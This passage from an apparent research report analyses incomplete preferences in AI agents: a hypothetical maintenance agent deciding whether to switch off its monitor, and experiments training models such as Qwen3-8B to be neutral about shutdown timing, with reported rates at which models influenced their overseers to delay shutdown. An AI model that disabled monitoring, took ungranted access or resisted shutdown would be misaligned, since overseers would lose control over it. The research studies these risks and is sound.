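A trained network produces some output for any input, so one can object that k is settled and we just don't know it. This is a good objection with respect to outputs, but the network receives only a description of a plan, and the same plan has many descriptions.

Suppose the agent chooses as if k were −0.5 when the plan is described as "switch off the monitor", and as if k were 0.4 when it is described as "pause the logging service to free memory". The agent's choice is then settled under each description, but there is no single answer for the plan itself. Improving the plan to (7.2, 7.2, 1) makes it worth 6.7 under the first description and 7.6 under the second, so whether it beats N still depends on the description. Improving it to (7.6, 7.6, 1) makes it better than N under both. An experimenter who mixed the two descriptions would see the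 pattern that counts as evidence of a gap in the sweetening test. But a vague ranking describes this agent better, as it does when weights drift with the wording. Experiments are needed to find out how far real models' choices shift with wording.

A defender of the reply could count the two descriptions as different options. That restores a definite preference about each, but a preference about one exact string of text does little to help predict whether the system will switch off its monitor.

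Even a stable output may not reflect a preference. A bathroom scale loaded far beyond its limit may show the same reading every time without measuring the weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose, a subjective liking, and a judgement that takes everything into account. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, balances the results where possible, and then decides, even if some options remain unranked. An AI system may likewise produce an output without having ranked the options.

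This report treats preference as only a pattern of choice, which makes the reply stronger, but the reply still requires a pattern. Suppose the agent chooses (7, 7, 1) over N. If k is 0.4, it should also choose (7, 7, 1) over (7.3, 7.3, 0), but not over (7.5, 7.5, 0), and it should choose (5, 5, 1) over (5.3, 5.3, 0). If one value of k accounts for many such choices, under many descriptions, the agent has a preference about the monitor even though nobody trained it to have one. If no value comes close to accounting for them, the agent's choice over N is more like the reading on the scale.

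### Options outside the domain

A more basic reason to doubt that a new option creates a gap is that theories of incomplete preference describe only how an agent ranks options in a given set. If (7, 7, 1) is outside that set, the agent weakly prefers neither it to N nor N to it, but only because the comparison doesn't apply, as in Chang's example of the number five. The multi-utility theorem doesn't cover this case either, because its utility functions assign values only to outcomes in the set. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, holds that the objects of preference should be things the agent can conceive.

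Complete preferences don't solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) quotes the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that even a complete map of a consumer's preferences among n goods gives "absolutely no information" about the new map when another good appears.

Theories of unawareness deal with agents in this position. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) considers several assumptions about how such agents value things. One is that an agent gives two objects the same value if it is aware of no property or concept that distinguishes them. Suppose the maintenance agent has no input for s and no other way to tell whether a plan would switch off the monitor. It will then treat (7, 7, 1) like N. If someone improves the plan to (7.01, 7.01, 1), the agent will prefer it, as an indifferent agent would. The sweetening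 test therefore gives the opposite result from the one it gives for a gap, even though the agent has no attitude to switching off its monitor and would do so for a hundredth of a point.

Halpern and Piermont mainly study a condition between this and full awareness. Someone who has read a magazine article about quantum computers may know that they factor integers quickly but have no notion of a qubit state. Such a person is aware of the concept but not of the properties that define it. They may value a quantum computer more than an ordinary one, or they may give no weight to a difference they can't spell out. The paper has an assumption for each case. Similarly, the maintenance agent might know that some plans use "service mode" but not that service mode stops the monitoring. Language models are probably often in this middle position, since their training text contains words for most things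 people have thought of.

Unawareness also has its own behavioural sign. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) characterises an agent as unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null, meaning that changing what the agent's options lead to in either case never affects its preferences. An event that the agent considers impossible is also null, but its negation usually is not. An agent unaware that its monitor could be off would ignore any bonus that depended on the monitor being off, or on its being on. An agent that merely had a gap in its preferences would respond to a large enough bonus.

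### What changes when awareness grows

Suppose someone now explains to the agent what s is. Reverse Bayesianism is the best-known theory of how the agent's preferences should then change. In this theory new information adds possibilities, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning it rules them out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) defines a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences make four possible states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each of the original states splits in two.

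They assume that the discovery changes neither the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences nor its preferences conditional on the old states. The old consequences therefore keep their utilities, and the old states keep their relative probabilities. The maintenance agent might think a repair has a 0.6 probability of working and a 0.4 probability of failing, then learn that the repair could crash the monitor instead. If the agent gives the crash a probability of 0.2, the other two probabilities must fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which preserves their ratio of three to two.

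The theory does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. That is fair, but their theory also doesn't determine the utility of crashing the monitor, which k stands for. It also assumes that preferences are complete at every level of awareness, so an option is either outside the agent's domain or fully ranked, and a gap in preferences can't arise.

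Other models do allow gaps. Karni and Vierø describe one by Lehrer and Teper in which the agent has Knightian preferences, like those in Bewley's model, over the enlarged set of options. In another, by Asen Kochov, the agent knows its picture of the world may be incomplete and has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Lehrer and Teper's *Extension Rules or What Would the Sage Do?* (2014) studies a rule for extending an existing preference order to alternatives the agent has never considered.

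Unlike Karni and Vierø, Dietrich lets utilities change when awareness grows, but only by rescaling the utilities of preserved outcomes and shifting them by a constant. Learning that task success can reach 1000 preserves every old outcome, so the agent must rank those outcomes, and lotteries over them, as before. Learning about s may preserve none of them. If "scores 7 and 7" covered both plans that switch off the monitor and plans that don't, it now splits into two outcomes, and so does every other description of that kind. The rule about utilities then has nothing to apply to, so the theory constrains the agent's values least where the feature is completely new.

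Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement, even for probabilities. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, a possibility you hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely compared with the possibility that they are just warm friends, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

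A defender can split this into two steps, in which you first become aware of the party with all the old ratios intact and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since you receive no further evidence. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates awareness growth into two stages, in response to different counterexamples. Whichever side is right, the surprise party shows that a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones. The same could happen with values, since the maintenance agent might give weight to permissions partly because someone is checking, and learning that it can stop the checking might change w as well as fixing k.

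An agent may also expect its awareness to grow. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, discuss people who are deciding whether to become parents and know they can't yet imagine some of what matters. They propose that such a person ask how someone with the same beliefs and preferences but greater awareness would value the outcome. In simple cases, the person should now value the outcome at the probability-weighted average of the values they might later assign to it.

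Suppose the maintenance agent thinks that once it understands s, k will be either 2 or −1. If the probability of k = 2 is 0.25, the expected value of k is −0.25, and the agent prefers N for now. If the agent can say only that the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the expected value lies between −0.25 and 0.5, and the agent has a gap of Bewley's kind. This seems to be the clearest way for novelty itself to produce a gap, but it requires the agent to know a good deal already about what it is missing. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their principle may rarely apply, because the agent must have possible future values in mind. They also mention a weaker version that doesn't require the agent to assign the outcome a present value.

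An agent can even have an attitude to whatever it hasn't thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a utility to consequences the agent can't describe and that may not exist. A cautious system might give all these consequences a low value, and so avoid plans it expects to have unfamiliar results. But that would protect the monitor only if the system recognised that a plan was unfamiliar.

### Whether asking creates the attitude

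Explaining s to the agent and then asking what it prefers might reveal an attitude or produce one. Stuart Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* considers the same problem in people. Few of a person's preferences are present at any moment, but a question, an email or something on television can bring one to mind. Armstrong represents a person's judgements as a partial function, which compares some pairs of situations and is undefined for the rest. A "one-step hypothetical" is a short prompt about an issue new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them.

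When a reader asked whether such prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong answered "a bit of both". Armstrong expects the answers to depend on phrasing and timing, and to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do. But they won't be completely random, and how they vary with the prompt is informative.

Armstrong wants each prompt to be short and to come before any others, so that it changes the person as little as possible. A person can't answer thousands of prompts with each one coming first, so Armstrong treats the full set of answers as something to estimate. Developers can come much closer to this ideal with an AI system, because they can restore the same saved copy before every question and describe the monitor in a thousand different ways.

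If nearly all the copies give the same answer, the wording of the question probably had little effect. The system may still have constructed the attitude on the spot, but if it always constructs the same one, developers can predict its choice as well as if the attitude had already existed. If the answers vary with the wording, the wording explains much of the result. Restored copies can't show whether a system keeps the attitude it first expresses.

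### Which description fits

The best starting assumption about a new combination such as (14, 14) is that the agent has a definite preference that nobody has observed yet. The agent's rule covers both scores, and most of the rival rules that fit the training choices are contrived. Any gap in the agent's preferences will usually be one that its weights already produce among familiar options.

A familiar feature at an extreme value also suggests a hidden preference, but one that is much harder to predict. Each network extends the value of task success to scores above 20 in some way, and another network with the same training might extend it differently. Developers can often test increasingly extreme scores, such as 25, 50 and 100, to see whether the value levels off. If the result depends on how they present the numbers, the system is better described as having a vague ranking than a hidden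 preference.

Developers can't vary the monitor feature gradually, because s is either 0 or 1. If the system represents the feature, it may again have either a hidden preference or a vague ranking, and answers from restored copies can help show which. That s never varied isn't enough to establish a gap. Further support could be, for example, that the system has an imprecise estimate of how much the feature matters, or that it requires several valuations to agree. If the system doesn't represent the feature at all, it should be described as having no attitude yet. Its choices will look indifferent, and they may change as soon as someone explains what the plan would do.

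## Whether a system trained on a single score can have gaps

Engineers can write a range of acceptable weights into a program, but most AI systems get their preferences from training. There is a simple argument that training can't produce gaps:

1. Training adjusts a system to earn as much as possible of a single number, such as a reward.
2. Any two numbers are equal or unequal, so this number ranks every pair of options or counts them equal.
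3. The trained system ranks options as the number does.
4. So the system's preferences are complete.

The first line is roughly true of current methods. Developers usually want several things at once, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but as Wang notes, they settle the trade-offs during training, when they construct the reward. The other lines are less certain.

### Weighted sums and Pareto sets

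Wang accepts a version of this argument for agents designed as optimisers. On Wang's view, these agents can't identify hard choices because they can't distinguish equal options from incommensurable ones, where neither option is better but the two aren't equal. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and argues that both basic ways of pursuing several objectives have it.

One way to get a single score is to add up several scores with fixed weights. The totals for A and B are equal at w = 1/2, and A's is higher at w = 0.6, but the totals don't reflect that other weights were also acceptable.

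The other is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Researchers used it to compare hundreds of simulated policies for allocating donated livers in the United States, then left policymakers to choose among those that remained. Wang objects that the surviving options can be related in any way. All the points on a consumer's indifference curve survive, although the consumer values them equally. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both survive, although that choice is easy.

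This shows that Pareto methods put gaps in the wrong places, but they do still produce gaps. An agent that refuses to rank the surviving options behaves like the earlier agent that accepts every weight from 0 to 1, and so passes the sweetening test. Some of its gaps are absurd, such as its failure to rank (1000, 9) against B = (4, 10).

Wang's remedy is the ensemble of reward models described earlier, which has a preference only when all its members agree. It draws on the idea of permissible rankings, which Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz compare to jurors in the head of a conflicted person. Engineers already use ranges of weights in robust optimisation, but they assume that one weight is correct and they don't know which. Wang does not assume this. Wang has not tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Each member could still be trained on a single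 score, and the whole system would have gaps because no single member determines its preferences.

Wang treats large language models as a special case. A model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona predicts text and plays the part of someone deciding. It has no aim of its own to save money or see Gaudí's buildings, so an argument about optimisers doesn't directly apply to it. But then the single-score argument gives no reason to think the model's preferences are complete. The special case also seems less important once a model runs commands on a company's computers, at least if a preference is just a pattern in what a system chooses.

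### Scores learned from people

The training score often comes from human choices. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. People usually can't respond that the two answers are incomparable.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's utility function from the person's choices. The robot can then act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off. They prove that if the person is rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the person is only boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

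Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look boundedly rational to a robot learning their preferences, although the reversals come from being forced to choose. They conclude that the robot must not assume that human preferences are complete.

A small calculation shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose annotators have the same gaps as the maintenance agent. They split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but always choose A+ over A. Reward models commonly assume the Luce model, in which each option has one fixed strength. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting strengths predict these choices:

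| Pair | Annotators | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B strictly between A and A+, although no annotator does, and treats the annotators' even splits as partly error. Fitting a single score has filled the gap, so a system that maximises this reward will always take A+ over B.

Developers could let annotators answer "incomparable", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish this from "equal" or "unsure". Annotators may not need to make that distinction, because if developers include slightly improved versions of the same answers, the three-pair pattern will appear in the data whether or not the annotators have heard of incomparability.

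### What the training score leaves open

A system trained on a score that ranks everything does not necessarily learn that ranking. The score shapes the system during training, but the finished system usually chooses without using it. One danger Thornley lists is that the agent learns the wrong lesson even though developers get the rewards right.

Training can favour one way of choosing over another only if they get different scores. Suppose the score values options at w = 1/2. If every training menu contains an option that is best on all weights from 1/3 to 2/3, an agent whose preferences allow that whole range scores the same as an agent with w = 1/2, so nothing pushes it to narrow the range. But if training also offers A+ against B, an agent that picks between them at random scores 7.25 on average, while one that always takes A+ scores 7.5. Training will then tend to close the gap in the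 agent's preferences. So gaps are most likely to survive over choices that training never offered, or where closing them wouldn't raise the score.

That explains how a gap could survive training, but not how one would arise. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out and criticises Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's model of what agents learn about situations they never met in training. The model assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs best in training, however that function treats unvisited situations. Thorstad finds this implausible because agents learn general features. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Whether or not the assumption holds, every candidate in the model is a single reward function that ranks all options. As with the unknown k, observers can't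 tell which ranking the agent has, but the ranking has no gap. A gap could arise only if training produced something other than a single ranking of options.

### Training a gap on purpose

Thornley's proposal does this deliberately. It is motivated by theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown. In one theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. If its preferences are complete, it leaves the button alone only when it is exactly indifferent between the two, and even a slight improvement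 to either would end that indifference.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent believes and prefers, much as a dog will drop something it wants to eat when told to. This is a good reason not to infer catastrophe from the theorem, but it doesn't affect the point about indifference that led Thornley to turn to gaps.

A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, the agent has preferences among lives of equal length and none between lives of different lengths. Unlike the maintenance agent's gap between A and B, this one survives improvements of any size. (Thornley also argues that such an agent could avoid exploitative trades by making a plan and sticking to it.)

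Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, won't normally produce this. If an agent can always tell which state it is in, there is always a best policy that makes the same choice every time. If something relevant is hidden from it, every best policy may involve chance. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use this fact. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times in a row, with no memory of earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns

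λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Repeating a length lowers the reward. Dividing by m means that a long run earns no more than a short one just because it offers more coins.

With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 32 runs, an agent that always collects everything available earns about 15.9 in total if it chooses the same length every time, and about 32.7 on average if it tosses a fair coin before each run to choose the length. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it chose last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that every best policy under this reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

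So the single-score argument is invalid as it stands. The reward ranks every policy, where a policy is a whole way of choosing across the 32 runs, but the top-ranked policy has no preference between short and long runs.

### Results so far

The researchers measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. An 89 to 11 split still scores about 0.5.

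| System | Neutrality without the length discount | Neutrality with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents in one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The first row comes from Thornley and colleagues' original experiment, and the next three come from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026). They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. These networks collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for networks trained on an ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

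Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the work posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, reports the results for the two larger models. Their extra training used 2,048 prompts, and the test used kinds of task that were not in that training. For these two models, the middle column gives the score before the extra training.

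Thorstad objects that such agents lose a lot by being neutral about run length. Suppose a run lasts five steps if the agent presses the button and two if it doesn't. An agent with this gap presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. The usefulness measure leaves out this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss, which follows directly from a gap that no sweetening can close. Thornley expects it to be smaller in the real world, where an action changes the probabilities of different run lengths instead of fixing the length. There, the agent is meant to pursue its goals as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

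### Whether a trained coin toss is a gap

Cullen and colleagues follow Thornley in defining a missing preference as random choice, partly because the main alternative, sticking with the status quo, doesn't apply when there is no status quo. But indifferent agents and noisy agents also choose at random, so we still need the sweetening test to tell these cases apart.

Cullen and colleagues ran something close to this test on Llama-3.2-3B. In each of 1,000 test prompts, the model could delay shutdown to reach a coin worth 1 to 25 more than the one it could reach otherwise. It chose the long run with the better coin 436 times and the short run 564 times. A model indifferent to run length would always or almost always have taken the better coin.

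These totals could hide a definite ranking if the model always took the long run when the bonus was large and the short run when it was small. The neutrality score makes that unlikely. It is an average over prompts, so a score of 0.97 means that at most about 3% of them can have had a fixed answer. The model also distinguished between the coins, since it never delayed shutdown and then took the worse one. And its choices don't fit the Luce model, in which an improved option that is always chosen over the original must also have better odds than the original against every other option. This pattern distinguishes a gap from indifference, at least for bonuses of this size. Nobody has reported what the model does when the bonus is a thousand coins.

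A ranking that keeps changing could still explain the results. Suppose the model favours long runs on some occasions and short runs on others, and always chooses the one it favours at the time. In these prompts it would look exactly like a model with a gap. An experimenter can tell the two apart by letting the model give something up to make a long run more likely. A model with a changing ranking would do so whenever it favoured long runs, which is about half the time.

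Thornley's theory implies that a model with the intended gap would never give anything up to change the odds, but only with the additional assumption that an agent with no preference between two lotteries won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this assumption to someone who freely decides to settle a matter by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin.

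The assumption is plausible, but not every agent with gaps satisfies it. A fair toss between A and B is worth 7 to the maintenance agent on every weighting. A gamble with a 90% chance of A− and a 10% chance of (3, 10), a slightly worse version of B, is worth 5.87 at w = 1/3 and 7.13 at w = 2/3, so the agent doesn't rank it against the toss. If the agent picks between them at random, then half the time it will accept slightly worse versions of A and B to raise the chance of the first from 50% to 90%. A system with an ordinary gap between being shut down early and late could therefore still resist shutdown.

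In the experiments, the models could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. Llama-3.2-3B, which could do so by influencing a human overseer, did it 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% after training with the length discount. That is hard to interpret, since a model that had merely learned to toss coins would also score about 50%. The two larger models did better:

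| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Both models finish well below half, which counts against the explanations that they choose at random or that their ranking changes from moment to moment. But *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that, on control prompts, Llama-3.1-8B also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length. That looks more like a preference, a learned aversion to one kind of answer, than a gap. Qwen3-8B is better evidence for a trained gap, though still inconclusive. It responded in the right direction to each change in incentives, but it only weakly disfavoured influencing shutdown even when that was worse in every respect, so some of its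 remaining 30% may be noise.

### From planned gaps to unplanned ones

These experiments refute the claim that training on a single score can't produce gaps, but they are weak evidence that gaps arise without anyone intending them, especially over options a system has never represented. The researchers had to design an unusual reward, repeat each situation 32 times or more, and keep the agents from remembering what they had done. Networks trained on an ordinary reward chose one length almost every time. If anything, this suggests ordinary training removes gaps over the choices it covers.

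Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception. Before the extra training, it already gave the short run about a 21% chance, which nobody had planned. That could be a gap or noise, and the published results don't include the sweetened comparisons that would tell the two apart.

The trained gaps also concern options that the systems represent well. In the language-model tests of neutrality, the prompts described short and long runs with better and worse results, and the habit carried over to new prompts of the same kind. The maintenance agent had no comparable training about its monitor, because s never varied and so no reward favoured either a random or a definite choice about it. If the agent has a gap there, something other than the kind of training that produced the gap in Qwen3-8B must have caused it.

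## How later choices could fill a gap

An agent with a gap in its preferences must still act when the choice arrives, whether the gap came from training or design. The maintenance agent will do either A = (10, 4) or B = (4, 10), although it prefers neither to the other. If doing A doesn't change its preferences, it will be just as undecided next time. If doing A creates a lasting preference for A, the choice has filled the gap, and any tests that developers ran beforehand were on an agent whose preferences have since changed.

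### Completing a ranking

An agent can always fill its gaps without giving up any preference it already has. Szpilrajn's extension theorem (1930) states that every partial ranking has a completion, a complete ranking that keeps the existing preferences and adds the missing ones.

The proof is short for a finite list of options. If two options, x and y, are unranked, we can put x above y. Transitivity then also puts everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. These new rankings can't contradict an earlier preference, because that would require y to have already been at least as good as x, and the two were unranked. Repeating this step eventually ranks every pair.

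Since y could just as well have gone above x, there are usually many completions. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) notes that n options with no rankings among them have n! completions without ties, or 720 for six options. The maintenance agent already ranks A+ over A over A−, which leaves 120 completions. Only eight of those fit a single weight between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, no weight fits a ranking with N = (7, 7) above both A and B, because at least one of A and B is always worth 7 or more.

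The theorem says nothing about which completion an agent will reach, or whether it will move towards one at all.

### What can happen at the moment of choice

If the agent does A, it may simply have picked, as the ice-cream customer does between pistachio and mint. Picking settles that one choice but doesn't change the range of acceptable weights.

Or the agent may have applied a fixed rule for breaking deadlocks. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler published a well-known model of this in 2010. Their agent has two rankings. One is incomplete, like Bewley's, and contains the preferences the agent could defend to anybody, which they call objectively rational. The other is complete and contains those nobody could talk the agent out of, which they call subjectively rational. If the complete ranking respects the incomplete one, and favours a guaranteed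 outcome over an uncertain option whenever the incomplete one doesn't rank the two, then under some standard conditions the agent ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the agent's set of probabilities.

With weights in place of probabilities, this rule scores N at 7, A+ at 6.33, A and B at 6, and A− and M = (2, 13) at 5.67. The agent already has this ranking before it chooses between A and B, so the choice adds nothing to it. No single weight fits the ranking. It also violates independence, because the agent scores a coin toss between A and B at 7 but each of them at only 6.

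A third possibility is that the agent has learned something. In Abul Naga and Papi's model, an undecided agent goes through finitely many stages, keeping all its earlier preferences and adding more at each one, until its ranking is complete. The maintenance agent might hear from the company's managers that a point of task success is worth at least as much to them as a point of respect for permissions, and so drop every weight below 1/2. An observer who pooled its choices from before and after it learned this would find violations of both WARP and WARNI, though the agent was never inconsistent at any one time. Real learning sometimes removes a preference, for instance if the agent discovers that it misheard the managers, but the model rules this out.

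Finally, the agent may have committed itself. On Chang's view, when two options are on a par and existing reasons don't settle the choice, a person can put their will behind one option and so create a new reason for it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, compare this to making a promise, which also creates a new reason. For Joseph Raz, reasons often leave several options eligible, and the will only settles which one a person takes, without making it better supported than the others. Someone who becomes a clarinettist may later have reasons to continue, such as years of training, but on Raz's view these come from what followed the choice, whereas for Chang the commitment itself creates a reason.

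Each account leads to different expectations about an agent that has just done A:

| What happened | A or B next time | A or N, a new choice |
|---|---|---|
| It picked | either | either |
| It applied the lowest-value rule | either, since they tie | N |
| It learned that w is at least 1/2 | A | A |
| It committed to giving task success at least half the weight | A | A |

The last two rows are the same, so these choices can't distinguish learning from commitment. Developers could tell them apart by running many copies of the agent from one saved state. If the copies all receive the same information, learning should shift their choices in the same direction. Commitment could lead some copies to choose A and others to choose B, and each would then keep to its choice.

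### One binding choice

Suppose the agent treats its choices as binding, so that whenever it chooses one option over another, it discards every weight at which the chosen option is worth less. At weight w, A is worth 4 + 6w and B is worth 10 − 6w, so A is worth less whenever w is below 1/2. Choosing A therefore narrows the agent's range from [1/3, 2/3] to [1/2, 2/3]. Choosing B instead would have narrowed it to [1/3, 1/2].

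| Pair | Before | After choosing A over B | After choosing B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | gap | prefers A | prefers B |
| A+ and B | gap | prefers A+ | gap |
| A and N | gap | prefers A | prefers N |
| B and N | gap | prefers N | prefers B |
| A and M | gap | gap | prefers M |
| A+ and M | gap | prefers A+ | prefers M |
| Ranked pairs, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 13 |

The agent that chose A now prefers A to N, although nobody has offered it that choice. N is worth 7 at every weight, and A is worth at least 7 once w is at least 1/2. But A and M remain unranked. M is worth 13 − 11w, so A is worth more than M only when w is above 9/17 (about 0.53), and the range still includes weights above and below that value.

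An agent that chooses B first ends up behaving very differently from one that chooses A first, though both started with identical preferences and could have made that first choice by coin toss. When all six options are available, the agent that began with A always takes A+ and uses access nobody granted, while the agent that began with B always takes M, the most cautious option.

The choice settles other comparisons mainly because the agent adopted weights. If the agent had added only "A over B" and whatever transitivity requires, it would have gained one further preference, A+ over B, and A and N would still be unranked. So the effect of a choice depends on what the agent takes itself to have settled. A policy on how to trade task success against permissions applies to comparisons the agent has never faced, whereas a decision about two particular plans settles little else.

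Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a commitment built into a robot will produce new hard cases. If designers make it always choose P over R, it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved R. That is partly right here. If B is improved to (4, 11), the agent that committed to A has no preference between A and the new option, because A scores higher only when w is above 7/13. But the agent had no preference between those two before the commitment either, since discarding weights can remove gaps but never create them. A new hard case would need something extra, such as two commitments that the agent can't keep together.

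The same mechanism could settle the agent's attitude to its monitor. Let k again be the value of switching the monitor off, and suppose the agent has a preference only if every value of k from −1 to 1 agrees. It then has a gap between N and (7, 7, 1), the same plan with the monitor off. If it takes (7, 7, 1) once, perhaps only because that plan came first in a list, and treats the choice as binding, it discards every negative k. From then on it will prefer to switch the monitor off whenever two plans are otherwise the same. (An agent might also let past choices bind for another reason, to avoid trading its way to a loss.)

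### Whether people's choices bind

Psychologists have argued for decades that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of recalling one they already had. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) add that the first preference constructed can be arbitrary even when later ones are consistent with it.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer counted, so either could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were above the median were willing to pay 57% to 107% more than the rest. For a cordless keyboard, the 20%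 of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest would pay $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues explain this in much the same way as the narrowing of w. A shopper has a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. At $25, which falls inside both ranges, the shopper could buy or decline either wine. If the shopper agrees to buy the average wine at $25, for whatever reason, that "foundational" choice becomes a precedent, and the shopper must now value the rare wine at more than $25 too. Later choices are consistent with each other, so an economist who saw only those would think they came from preferences the shopper had all along.

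The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products. To rule out that explanation, another experiment used an unpleasant 30-second noise, which all 132 participants heard before they put a price on it. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, some were asked about 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. Over nine trials, participants stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear noises of different lengths. The averages were about 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents after no question. The difference remained as participants gained more experience of the noise.

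These experiments are better evidence that first valuations are malleable than that choosing fixes them. A number can influence people's answers whether or not they decide anything, and Ariely and colleagues leave open how it does so. Later attempts to repeat the findings also cast doubt on the size of the arbitrary part of these valuations. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects for ordinary goods, and in 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and also found a smaller effect.

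A more direct method is to ask people to rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. But *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) warns that many such studies share a flaw that Chen and Risen identified. Ratings are noisy, so someone who gives two items the same rating may still like one more. The choice then reveals which one, and the second ratings can move apart even if choosing changed nothing. The maintenance agent could mislead an observer in the same way. If it had a hidden but fixed weight of 0.6, it would take A over B and later A over N, as if the first choice had bound it.

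Memory also seems to matter. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments of this kind with healthy people and amnesic patients. In both groups, ratings shifted only for items that the person correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. If that is right, a choice creates a preference only when the person remembers making it.

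### Where an AI system could keep a choice

An AI system can carry a choice forward in the text of the current conversation, in notes that it stores and rereads, or in its network if developers train it further. A system with none of these is like the amnesic patients, and each choice it makes affects later ones no more than a pick would.

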